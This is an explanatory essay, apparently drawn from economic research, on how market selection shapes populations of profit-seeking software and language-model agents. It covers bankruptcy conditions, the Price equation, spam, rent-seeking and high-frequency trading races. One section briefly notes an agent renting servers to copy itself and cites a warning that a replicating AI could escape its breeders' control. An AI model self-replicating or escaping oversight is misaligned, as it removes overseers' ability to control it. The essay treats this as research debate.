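# What Market Selection Favors Among Profit-Seeking Autonomous Agents

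## What it means for an agent to earn its own running costs

In the economics of software, an agent is a program that acts on its own to earn money. Some agents trade shares, bid for advertising space or inflate view counts. Others compete over the order of transactions on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. More recently, people have given language models a starting balance and told them to run a shop. Someone must pay each agent's running costs, which include computing, data, fees and network access. Owners tend to keep, fund and copy the agents that bring in more than they cost, and to shut down the others. This process, called market selection, can greatly change a population of agents even if no individual agent changes.

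### From trading programs to language models

The simplest agents follow a fixed rule. A trading program might buy a share whenever it is cheaper on one exchange than on another, and sell it where the price is higher. The programmer knows the strategy because they wrote it, and can predict most of the running costs (a server, a price feed, exchange fees).

A language-model agent is less predictable. It consists of a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing, plus tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Its costs depend on how it behaves, because providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. An agent that reasons at length before acting therefore costs more than one that answers at once. Much of its behavior depends on its system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before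 every task. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that differences in the system prompt alone were enough to make the agents behave very differently.

### The survival condition

Suppose an agent starts with a balance B, and in each period t takes in revenue R(t) and pays running costs C(t). It survives to period T only if

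B + [R(1) − C(1)] + … + [R(n) − C(n)] ≥ 0, for every n up to T.

The condition must hold for every n because an agent that would be profitable on average can still run out of money during an early series of losses. An agent that loses L each period lasts about B/L periods.

In an experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer to an arithmetic problem. In one of the markets, it also paid 1 unit for every token it wrote, and whether its answer was right did not affect its balance. Agents in that market averaged 309 tokens in the first round. An agent that continued at that rate would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth, while one that wrote no more than 100 tokens a round could go on forever.

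The condition also doesn't require an agent to maximize anything. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes the economist Armen Alchian's version from 1950: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." A lucky agent can pass this test as easily as a clever one. Alchian compared it to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. In the theory of market selection, maximizing expected profit and maximizing the chance of survival are different aims. According to Blume and Easley, losses can remove a firm either by exhausting the past earnings it lives on or by driving away the investors who fund it.

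### Who does the copying

Bankruptcy by itself only removes agents from a population. For the survivors' traits to spread, something must copy them. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual minimal conditions in 1970: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants survive and multiply more than others. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find all three conditions in ordinary product markets, where goods differ, new versions descend from old ones, and purchases determine which lines continue. By their account, most computer viruses don't meet the conditions because they have no source of variation, even though some copy themselves much more successfully than others.

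The copier of a commercial agent is most often its owner, who tries several versions, drops those that lose money and runs more copies of those that make money. To imitate this in their experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one whose system prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Investors have a similar effect when they put more capital into a profitable strategy, which then runs at a larger scale with no change to its code. Rivals also copy each other. Boudry and Friederich stress how freely companies borrow from each other's products, and they doubt that markets resemble Darwinian evolution very closely because this borrowing tangles the lines of descent. Such copying probably helps a profitable strategy, since it lets the strategy outlive the firm that invented it.

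Finally, an agent with enough money might copy itself by renting another server and starting a second instance. The dispute in the literature is sharpest on this point. Boudry and Friederich borrow a distinction from animal breeding, calling a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if they do not. Selection among wild animals tends to produce selfishness, but dog breeders have produced meekness by letting meek dogs breed. Commercial AI is still domesticated, they argue, so even ruthless competition need not favor selfish systems. Their best example is aviation, where airlines competing for passengers made flying safer. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans also decide, at least initially, which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow.

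Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, are less reassured. They argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures harder to catch, and that a system that learns to replicate could escape the breeder's control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between a human-controlled "breeder" setting and an open "ecosystem", but think regulators cannot use it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

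The aviation example has a more basic weakness, though, as evidence about costs to others. Passengers choose the airline and also die in the crash, so the people selecting are the people at risk. The owner of a click-fraud bot selects for a bot that is obedient and effective, but the fraud harms other people. Domestication protects the breeder's interests but does much less for people who had no say in the breeding, and Boudry and Friederich themselves warn against reading "domesticated" as "safe".

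An agent that pays its own bills differs from a bot whose owner keeps it running only while it is profitable. The agent holds its own money, and its server stops when the money runs out. The bot has no balance, so its owner decides when to shut it down, and may keep it through a bad month or close it in a good one after receiving a lawyer's letter. Trading firms and click farms run bots like this. If the owner cares only about profit, both arrangements select for much the same strategies, and the practical difference is that a court can fine the owner.

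### Transfers, waste and damage

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. It can be helpful: a trading program that brings prices on two exchanges into line also helps investors who have never dealt with it. Since those investors pay it nothing, the benefit does not keep the program alive, any more than a harm to strangers would kill it. An activity's private return is what it earns for the agent after running costs. Its social return is what it adds for everyone:

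social return = private return + external benefits − external costs.

An agent's income can far exceed the value it creates when that income is a rent, meaning income from capturing value that already exists. For example, a bot that buys concert tickets at face value and resells them at a markup collects a rent, because it makes money without adding any seats.

Taking value from someone is not in itself a loss to society, however, since one person's loss is another's gain. Economists had long treated transfers as essentially costless overall for this reason, but Tullock (1971) pointed out in *The Cost of Transfers* that where a transfer is likely, people will spend resources trying to get it or prevent it. He applied the idea to theft and war, among other things.

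Suppose a burglar spends $30 on tools and time, breaks a $40 window and leaves with $100 in cash. The householder had already spent $20 on a lock. The burglar is up $70 and the householder is down $160, so together they have lost $90. The $100 is a transfer and cancels out. The $90 loss consists of $50 of waste, which the two sides spent on the contest over the money, and $40 of direct damage. If many burglars chase the same $100, their combined spending can rise until it consumes most of the prize, a process called rent dissipation. Spending on faster computers can be the same kind of waste as spending on the burglar's tools.

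### Email spam and the external-cost ratio

A simple way to compare harmful activities is to divide the cost they impose on others by what they earn for the people who do them. The best-known application of this external-cost ratio is to email spam. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Using data from computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations, it put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million a year, which gives a ratio of about 100.

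The figure is rough, as the economist Joshua Gans showed in *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (Digitopoly, 2012). About $14 billion of the cost was users' time. That assumes users spend five seconds on each message that gets past the filters, at a wage of $25 an hour, which implies around a billion messages a day. Gans asked around and thought one second was more accurate, which cuts the $14 billion to $2.8 billion. The other $6.5 billion of the cost was spending on anti-spam technology. Gans also put the spammers' revenue at about $300 million, not $200 million. These inputs give the following ratios.

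| Time per message | Total cost | Ratio if spam earns $200 million | Ratio if spam earns $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $20.5 billion | 103 | 68 |
| 1 second | $9.3 billion | 47 | 31 |

Two modest changes therefore shift the ratio by a factor of three, and other choices shift it further. Comparing American costs with worldwide revenue makes the ratio too low. Counting all the technology spending makes it too high as a measure of waste, because some of that spending is profit for security firms, as Digitopoly notes, and is therefore a transfer. The denominator also matters. An earlier version of *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) put the loss at $100 per dollar of *profit*. Profit is smaller than revenue, so the same loss per dollar of revenue is a worse result. Still, none of the combinations in the table brings the ratio close to 1, and the earlier version put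 spam's ratio at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars. Such numbers can probably give only an order of magnitude, but that is enough to show that the losses from spam far exceed its revenue.

The ratio measures how much harm comes with each dollar earned, and a ratio of 1 is not a break-even point, either. A thief who takes $100 with no effort and no damage has a ratio of 1, though society as a whole has lost nothing. The split between transfer, waste and damage must be analyzed separately.

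Spam meets the survival condition because the $200 million has to cover only the spammers' own costs, which don't include the $20 billion. Spammers also shifted part of their running costs onto strangers by sending mail through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Competition did not eliminate this practice. Rao and Reiley describe independent spammers, each with an online store, giving way to a specialized industry of merchants, botnet operators and advertisers. They estimated that without filters users would receive 100 times as much spam, though email would probably have died out first. But spammers adapted to the filters, and Rao and Reiley fault many policy proposals for assuming that they would not. Gans had suggested reducing spammers' revenue instead, by having email providers answer every spam message with false customer details until the real buyers were impossible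 to find. He learned that US law would apparently treat this as an attack.

### Favoring harm, or ignoring it

Spam shows that market selection can tolerate an enormous external cost. It does not show that selection *rewards* external costs, and people often run these claims together. A standard identity from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, separates them. Let x be the cost an agent imposes on others and w the number of copies of it in the next period, counting the agent itself if it survives. If copies are faithful, then

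change in the average of x = covariance of w and x ÷ average of w.

If harmful agents leave as many copies as harmless ones, the covariance is zero and selection leaves harm at its starting level, which may be high. If harmful agents leave more copies, selection makes the average agent more harmful over time.

There is reason to expect the second outcome in some markets. If two agents do the same job for $100 at a full cost of $90, an agent that pays the full cost earns $10. If the other agent shifts $20 of the cost onto strangers, it earns $30, and its owner has three times as much to spend on copies. Harm can also spread when it saves no money itself, if it is a correlated trait, meaning one that changes along with something the market prices. For example, a language model that reasons less uses fewer tokens, and may also make more mistakes.

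The covariance can also be negative if payers check the work before paying or if courts make the agent's owner pay for the damage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how accurate this checking must be. In the model, behavior that benefits humans reduces an AI lineage's immediate reproduction, and mutual benefit alone does not make that behavior spread. Humans must direct their support to the well-behaved systems, and if they identify those systems too inaccurately, selection does not favor the behavior.

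The sign of the covariance thus depends on the particular market and its rules. Evidence on it has to come from the surviving agents' earnings, the harm they do to other people, the useful service they provide and, above all, what happened to them when the rules changed.

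## What economic theory says about which agents survive

Economists have argued since 1950 about whether markets favor any kind of firm. The argument began over textbook models, which treat firms as if they maximized profit. Critics objected that no manager has the information to do this, and several economists replied that managers don't need it, because competition removes the firms that choose badly. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later named this claim the market selection hypothesis. Most of the theory concerns firms and investors, but it probably fits programs better, since a program follows its strategy more rigidly than a manager does and costs much less to copy.

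### Positive profit or maximum profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argues that survival requires a positive profit and that an agent can meet this condition with little foresight. In one of his examples, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, and only one road has gas stations. Soon the only people still driving are those who happened to choose that road. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict this without knowing anything about the travelers. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, even though no traveler has changed route.

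Alchian also warned against treating survival as evidence of skill. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long record of success therefore means little unless one knows how many players started. Similarly, if an owner launches ten thousand trading bots, the best one's record after a year is weak evidence of skill.

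Other economists wanted a stronger conclusion. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, the standard for survival rises until only firms close to the maximum profit can cover their costs. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used this reasoning as a general defense of the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. He wrote that a firm that happens to act like a profit-maximizer "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand" (quoted in Blume and Easley 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*), while other firms tend to shrink unless outsiders subsidize them. He therefore saw little point in asking businessmen how they made their decisions, which he compared to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

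If positive profit is enough to survive, a useful agent can last indefinitely beside a more profitable one that harms strangers. If only profit-maximizers survive, an agent that passes up income from harming strangers will eventually disappear, because it isn't maximizing profit.

### What the stronger claim leaves out

Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson were sympathetic to evolutionary arguments but thought economists used this one too casually. Winter pointed out in 1964 that selection works only if firms' habits persist. A firm that maximizes profit by accident this year must follow the same rule next year, or its growth will not spread the rule. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter built a model in which Friedman's conclusion holds. As Blume and Easley describe it, firms reinvest their earnings, and the profit-maximizers grow fastest and take over. But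 the model holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology, so the same rule is always best.

Nelson and Winter themselves noted that the ranking of rules might change with market conditions. For example, exploiting price gaps between exchanges may be the most profitable strategy in the market when few bots do it, and one of the worst when thousands do. Blume and Easley's 2002 model lets prices respond to the growth of firms. Only profit-maximizers survive in its steady states, but the market need not reach one, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

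Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that when profits are random, a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends will almost surely fail eventually. Such a firm pays out any reserves above some limit, so a long enough series of losses will exhaust what it keeps.

For example, suppose an agent starts with $10, and each round it gains $1 with probability 0.6 and loses $1 otherwise. If its owner withdraws everything above $10, the agent is certain to go bankrupt eventually. If the owner withdraws nothing, the chance that it ever goes bankrupt is (0.4/0.6)^10, or under 2%. The first owner may well be happier, having spent the money. But after a long time, the surviving agents will mostly be those whose owners took out less than a profit-maximizer would.

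### Accurate beliefs and patience

The theory is most exact for investors who bet against each other. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible future event. Survival in such a market depends only on the accuracy of a trader's beliefs and on the trader's discount factor, which is the weight given to consumption next period compared with consumption now. Traders with a higher discount factor are more patient and save more. Traders' attitudes to risk do not affect who survives in the long run.

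A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is enough to show why. One trader correctly believes that the chance of heads is 60%, and another believes it is 50%. Both save the same fraction of their wealth each round and divide their bets between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. After heads, the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. After tails it shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in its logarithm is

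0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020,

or about 2% a round. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader will typically be more than 20,000 times as rich after 500 rounds.

Patience can reverse this. If the accurate trader saves 95% of wealth each round and the mistaken trader saves 97%, the mistaken trader gains about 2.1% a round on the accurate one by saving more. That is slightly more than it loses by being less accurate, so it ends up with nearly all the wealth.

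In incomplete markets, where traders cannot bet on every event, even an accurate trader who is as patient as the others can disappear. Blume and Easley give the example of optimists who bid up the price of an asset until an accurate trader sees little point in buying it. The accurate trader sensibly consumes more now and saves less, and so gradually disappears. Their survey also reports a 2005 model in which uninformed traders survive because informed traders have to pay for their information.

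Most markets in which autonomous agents work are incomplete. An advertising bot, for instance, can't buy a contract that pays out if the advertising network changes its rules. The result for complete markets also covers only how wealth moves between traders. Blume and Easley deliberately leave out imitation, partly because they think that in developed financial markets people trade much faster than they learn from each other. That is less likely to be true of programs that an owner can copy in seconds.

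### When hurting a rival pays

Bankruptcy depends on an agent's own profit, but copying often depends on how that profit compares with other agents' profits. An investor who can fund only five bots will choose the five with the best results. Similarly, new prompts in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues came only from the five most profitable survivors.

Mark Schaffer found in *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* (1989) that under this kind of selection, the profit-maximizer may not be the most likely to survive when firms are large enough to affect each other's profits. A firm can improve its chance of survival through what biologists call spite, which here means lowering its own profit if that lowers its rivals' profits even more.

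Suppose two firms produce a good at no cost, and its price is $120 minus $1 for every unit they sell in total. If each sells 40 units, the price is $40 and each earns $1,600. Neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output. If one of them sells 50 units instead, the price falls to $30, and that firm earns $1,500 while its rival earns $1,200. The expansion cost the firm $100 and its rival $400, so an investor who backs the more profitable firm will choose the one that expanded. Firms competing for that investor have an incentive to expand until each sells 60 units, when the price is zero and neither earns anything.

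Customers gain more from this contest than the firms lose. But spite can take less helpful forms. Suppose an agent spends $5 flooding a rival's server with junk requests, which costs the rival $20. If there are only two agents, the attacker ends up $15 ahead of its rival. If it has ten rivals, their average loss is only $2, so the attacker falls $3 behind the average rival. Sabotaging a single rival therefore improves an agent's relative position mainly in small markets. An action that hurts every rival at once, such as a price cut, can also do so in larger markets.

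### When selection makes agents more harmful

In Schaffer's argument, a firm gains an advantage by harming its rivals. Harming strangers gives no such advantage, because strangers are not competing for the investor's money. Whether harm to strangers spreads depends on its covariance with fitness in the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970.

Let agents of type i hold a share s(i) of all the capital in a market. In each round they multiply their capital by a growth factor w(i) and do harm x(i) per unit of capital. The average growth factor is W = Σ s(i)w(i), and the average harm is X = Σ s(i)x(i). After one round, type i holds the share

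s(i)w(i)/W.

If copying is faithful, each type is as harmful as before, so the new average harm is Σ s(i)w(i)x(i)/W. Subtracting the old average gives

change in X = [Σ s(i)w(i)x(i) − WX] / W.

The expression in brackets is a covariance, since it is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. This is therefore the Price equation for faithful copying. The full equation has a second term for copies that differ from their originals, as they will if agents learn or owners modify them.

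Now consider a market with two types of agent. Useful agents grow 2% a round and harm no one. Extractive agents, which live on rents, grow 3% a round and do harm worth 10% of their capital. At the start, extractive agents hold 10% of the capital, so the average harm is 1% of capital. The covariance is

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.00009,

and the average growth factor is 1.021. Average harm therefore rises from 1% to about 1.009% of capital in the first round, which nobody would notice. But the ratio of extractive to useful capital grows by a factor of 1.03/1.02 every round, and after t rounds it is

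(1/9) × (1.03/1.02)^t.

Extractive agents hold about 23% of the capital after 100 rounds, half after 225 and 94% after 500.

In this calculation, the harm from extractive agents doesn't affect how fast they spread unless someone charges them for it. They do harm worth 10% of their capital, and their growth advantage is one percentage point, so a charge of one tenth of the harm cancels the advantage and a larger charge reverses it.

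| Charge, as a share of the harm | Growth of extractive agents per round | Their share after 100 rounds | Their share after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 23% | 94% |
| 10% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 12% | 1.8% | 8% | 4% |
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 0.1% |

In general, the charge per unit of harm that cancels a harmful agent's advantage is its extra growth divided by the harm it does. The most destructive activities can therefore be deterred with the lowest charge per unit of harm, if their profits are modest. Email spam would be a good candidate if anyone could collect the charge, because its external costs are very high relative to what spammers earn.

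A small charge, however, can reduce extractive agents' share of capital while the harm they do keeps growing. With a charge of 12% of the harm, their capital still grows 1.8% a round, so the total harm they do is about six times as large after 100 rounds. Stopping that growth would take a charge of 30%. If the charge is introduced only once extractive agents hold 94% of the capital, a 12% charge takes almost 2,500 rounds to bring them back to 10%, while a charge for the full harm takes 53. Enforcement is also never perfect. If a regulator catches an agent in only one round out of twenty, the fine must be about 20% of the agent's capital, or twice the harm it did in that round, just to cancel its advantage over useful agents.

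The example also assumes constant growth rates, an assumption Nelson and Winter doubted. Extraction often becomes less profitable as more agents compete for the same victims. Suppose that extractive agents grow at 3% when they are rare, and that this rate falls by 0.2 percentage points for every tenth of the capital they hold. When they hold half the capital, their growth rate equals the useful agents' 2%, and the market settles there. Average harm stops rising at 5% of capital, five times its starting level.

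### Who sets the payoffs

The arithmetic depends on the assumption that extraction pays better than useful work. The economist William Baumol thought the relative payoff varied enormously between societies. In *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990), he proposed that there are always some enterprising people, and that what they do depends on the rewards available. Some build businesses, while others pursue lawsuits, political favors or private warfare, which may add nothing or do real damage.

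Baumol's cases come mainly from history. Respectable Romans could get rich from land, lending and public office, but they left much of commerce to freed slaves. He retells a story about a man who showed the emperor Tiberius an unbreakable glass, hoping for a reward. Tiberius asked whether anyone else knew how to make it, and when the man said no, had him beheaded so that gold would keep its value. In imperial China, ambitious men studied for the civil service examinations because an official position brought prestige and opportunities for bribes.

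Such cases illustrate the idea more than they test it, and they cannot show how large the effect of the rules is. But Baumol's view predicts that if the rewards change, the same people will move into different work without any change in their character. This matters for automated agents because a programmer can switch an agent to different work in an afternoon, at least if both kinds of work need similar code.

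Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, is more pessimistic about competition itself. He assumes that business owners value ethical behavior but, as with most things people value, choose less of it when they are poorer. If one firm cuts its costs by hiring children, it can lower its prices. Its rivals' incomes then fall, which makes them less willing to pay for adult workers. In the extreme case, they must hire children too or close.

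Shleifer's analysis of corruption shows that competition spreads only some kinds of misconduct. Suppose an importer owes a $20 tariff and instead pays a customs officer $8 to overlook it. The importer saves $12 and can undercut honest rivals, and neither party has any reason to go to the police, so competition between importers spreads this kind of bribe. If the officer instead demands $8 for a permit the importer is already entitled to, the bribe raises the importer's costs, and the importer has good reason to complain. This kind of bribe can still spread when officials have to buy their jobs and need bribes to recover the price.

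His other examples are executive pay, corporate earnings manipulation and universities' commercial activities. He doesn't measure how much competition contributed to any of them, and he warns that conduct people condemn is not always inefficient. For example, child labor may be a family's only alternative to hunger. So even if he is right about ethics, it doesn't follow that competition raises external costs in each case.

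Shleifer has little faith in the usual remedies. Public opinion works too slowly, because in the short run most people want cheaper goods. Moral pressure works best on firms like Nike, whose brand earns enough to pay for good behavior, and regulation often fails where enforcement is weak. But he is optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies wealthier, and wealthier societies spend more on ethics. His optimism seems least justified for anonymous bots, because although their owners may also grow wealthier, the people the bots harm usually have no way to pay the owners to stop.

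### When competition leaves ethics alone

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) makes the best argument on the other side. It shows that under certain conditions the intensity of competition has no effect on a firm's ethics, even if customers prefer an unethical product, such as a false medical certificate.

Imagine a factory that can reduce its pollution with a filter costing $1 per unit of output. The owner values the cleaner air at $1.20 per unit, and the customers don't care. If we count the owner's conscience as part of the cost, the filter makes each unit 20 cents cheaper. The owner therefore installs it whether the factory has no rivals or fifty, and then chooses the best price. More generally, the owner improves the firm's conduct up to the point where

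αW′ = c′ + φ′.

Per unit, slightly better conduct benefits society by W′, raises production cost by c′ and costs the customer φ′, which is negative if customers like good conduct. The weight the owner gives to the benefit to society is α. The condition does not include demand or the number of rivals.

Competition does not change the model's result because it has two effects that cancel exactly. When customers prefer bad conduct, a firm with more rivals loses more customers by behaving well, which is the usual reason for thinking that competition corrupts. But competition also reduces the profit on each customer, so the firm loses less when one leaves. For the effects to cancel, owners must care about harm in proportion to what they sell, the cost of good conduct must also rise in proportion to sales, and firms must be able to change their prices freely.

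The importance of free prices is clearest in a market where a regulator fixes them, as with taxi fares in many cities. If all the firms are alike and serve the whole market between them, Dewatripont and Tirole find that the condition becomes

αW′ − c′ = φ′ηL,

where η measures how strongly a firm's customers respond to its price and L is the profit margin as a fraction of the price. A firm that can choose its price sets L equal to 1/η, so ηL is 1 and the earlier condition returns. If the regulator holds the margin at 40% and new rivals raise η from 2 to 5, ηL rises from 0.8 to 2. Customers' wishes then carry two and a half times as much weight. This is good if they want honesty and bad if they want a driver who speeds.

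The result also fails when an ethical firm cannot cover its costs. Suppose a unit costs $10 to make without the filter and $11 with it, and competition has driven the price down to $10. The factory's owner values the cleaner air enough to sell at that price and lose $1 on every unit. A rich owner could cover that loss for years, but a firm with only its revenue could not. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that in such cases highly ethical firms end up imitating less ethical ones. The two economists would rather shelter the highly ethical firms from intense competition than weaken competition policy in general.

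For agents that must earn their own running costs, this exception is probably more important than the main result. The model also takes the firms and their owners' values as given, and describes how each firm behaves as competition increases, but not which firms grow. If two firms charge the same price and only one pays for a filter, the one without it has an extra dollar per unit to reinvest. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (Ponthière and Stevens, 2025) similarly argues that competitive pressure lets less ethical suppliers push out highly ethical ones.

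Another objection concerns what customers can see. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, keep most of the original model but assume that customers know only the average conduct of an industry. With n firms, each firm's good behavior improves that average by only 1/n as much as it improves the firm's own conduct. The firm pays the whole cost and shares the reward with its rivals, so the condition becomes

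αW′ = c′ + φ′/n.

Conduct now worsens as the number of firms grows if customers value good conduct. It improves if customers prefer bad conduct, because no firm can win many customers by behaving the worst.

In one of their examples, a firm's level of conduct a satisfies a − v/n = α/(1 + a), where n is the number of firms, v is how much customers value good conduct, and α is the strength of the owner's conscience. If v and α are both 1, conduct is 1.41 with one firm and 0.69 with ten, and the owner's conscience keeps it from falling below 0.62 however many firms enter. If a bot's owner cares only about profit, α is zero and, with v still 1, the bot's conduct is 1/n, which approaches zero as more firms enter.

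Verification can break this link, since a payer who checks each agent's work no longer has to rely on the industry's reputation. Baland and Ferroni mention eco-labels and fair-trade labels as partial solutions. They also find that conduct improves if firms own shares in each other, because each firm then gets back some of the benefit its good behavior brings to the others. Collusion between separate firms does not help, because it leaves customers no better informed.

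### Experiments on people

In these models, competition changes people's conduct but not their values. Experiments have tested whether it makes people behave worse in practice, and early results conflicted. In a study by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, more participants gave up money to save a mouse when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later studies with other designs were inconclusive.

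Huber, Dreber and colleagues (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023) dealt with this by running many designs at once. They invited research teams to design an online experiment with one competitive condition and one control condition, using real money and no deception. Huber and colleagues drew 50 at random from the 95 designs submitted, and 45 of those 50 teams delivered working software. They then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each.

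The designs varied widely. In one, participants solved puzzles for £0.10 each and reported their own scores, which made it easy to cheat. In the competitive condition, they also received £0.70 for reporting more solutions than a randomly chosen opponent. In another design, 25 people competed at a dull computer task for a £10 prize, and the researchers then measured how much of a separate £0.50 they gave to charity.

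On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive condition would behave worse than one from the control condition about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

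The differences between designs were larger than the average effect. Seven of the 45 experiments found a harmful effect at the usual 5% level, and two found a beneficial one. Huber and colleagues estimate that a single design drawn at random could plausibly give anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 to a beneficial one of 0.31, so a single experiment with mice can't settle the question. There are also reasons to doubt the small average effect. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect. Participants also dropped out unevenly in four experiments, and allowing for this reduces the estimate to 0.066.

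In 26 of the designs, bad behavior directly improved a participant's chance of winning, as in the puzzle contest. This is the situation in which selection would favor it. The researchers found no clear difference between these designs and the others, but they had limited statistical power to detect one. The participants were also competing for prizes rather than survival, so nobody went bankrupt by behaving well and the winners were not copied. The experiments measure how competition changes a given person, which belongs in the Price equation's second term, but they don't measure the covariance.

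## High-frequency trading and the race for speed

High-frequency trading firms run programs that react to news within millionths of a second and usually hold what they buy only briefly. Some of these programs do useful work and others collect economic rents, often at the same firm and on the same equipment. Regulators can get complete records from exchanges, so economists have measured these rents more precisely than in most markets.

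### How a quote goes stale

Most stock exchanges run an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell a share at stated prices. The gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell is the spread. A market maker posts offers on both sides and tries to earn the spread. This provides liquidity, which means investors can trade immediately instead of waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade.

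Suppose a share is worth £10.00, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 or sell 1,000 at £10.01. Each investor who accepts one of these offers in effect pays £10 for the service. Then a price in Chicago jumps, and every fast firm knows the share is now worth £10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at £10.01, while other firms send orders to buy at that price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gets shares worth £10,050 for £10,010, and the market maker loses £40. Profiting from public news by reacting to it before others do is called latency arbitrage, or sniping.

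If four investors trade between one jump and the next, the market maker earns £40 from them. It loses all £40 in the next race if it is too slow to cancel its quote, so it cannot afford a narrower spread. The investors, who took no part in the sniping, therefore pay for it.

Now suppose five firms are equally fast and one of them is the market maker. Each wins a fifth of the races, so a sniper earns £8 per jump on average. The market maker takes £40 from investors and loses £40 in four races out of five, so it also earns £8. A slow firm earns nothing in either role. If fast equipment costs £5 per jump, more firms will buy it until there are eight, each winning £5 on average and spending £5. Together they then spend the whole £40 on equipment, which is complete rent dissipation. If all eight firms double their speed, each still wins one race in eight.

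In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame continuous trading for this contest. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, an exchange that handles messages one at a time must process one firm's message first. They compared the prices of an S&P 500 futures contract in Chicago and a New York fund that tracks the same index. A typical gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The gaps remained as frequent and as profitable, but a firm had to be faster to exploit them. They estimated that exploiting the gaps between this one pair was worth about $75 million a year.

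Much of the money went into the route between the two cities. *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016) describes a fiber-optic cable from the 1980s that followed railway lines and was about 300 miles longer than a straight line. In 2010 Spread Networks laid a straighter cable through the Appalachian Mountains, at a reported cost of $300 million. By the end of that year a rival had a microwave link running, and microwave operators soon advertised round trips about 30% faster than cable. Trading firms have also moved their algorithms from software to specialized chips and rented rooftops next to exchanges.

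### Measuring the race

An exchange's public data feed shows the winner of a race, whose order appears as a trade, but not the losers, whose orders don't change the order book. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) includes the losers by using every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the error messages sent to firms whose orders arrived too late. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the data, which contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

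"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" counts a race when at least two trading desks go for the same quote and at least one succeeds and one fails. Their messages must also arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, usually within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, it would have had at most about four. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of a share's trading day but accounted for about 22% of its trading volume.

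The average prize in a race was only about £2, or half a tick, a tick being the smallest step by which a price can change. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money a second later. But the prizes added up to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so an investor who trades £10,000 of shares pays about 50 pence toward these prizes. Investors paid just over 3 basis points per trade in total for liquidity, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut this cost by 17%.

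These figures depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| Longest gap between messages | Share of trading volume in races | Race profits as a share of all trading | Fall in the cost of liquidity without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 basis points | 7% |
| Main estimate (about 200 on average) | 21% | 0.42 basis points | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 basis points | 28% |
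| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 basis points | 42% |

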